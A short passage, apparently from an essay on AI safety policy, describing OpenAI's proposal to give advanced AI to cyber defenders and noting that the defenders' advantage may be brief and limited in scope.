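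Some safety spending can help without cooperation from sceptics. OpenAI proposes giving advanced AI to cyber defenders so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers gain the same abilities. Stronger defences protect people against attacks involving any company's model, even if that company takes few precautions. But OpenAI expects the defenders' advantage to be brief, and better cybersecurity would not prevent every kind of AI catastrophe.
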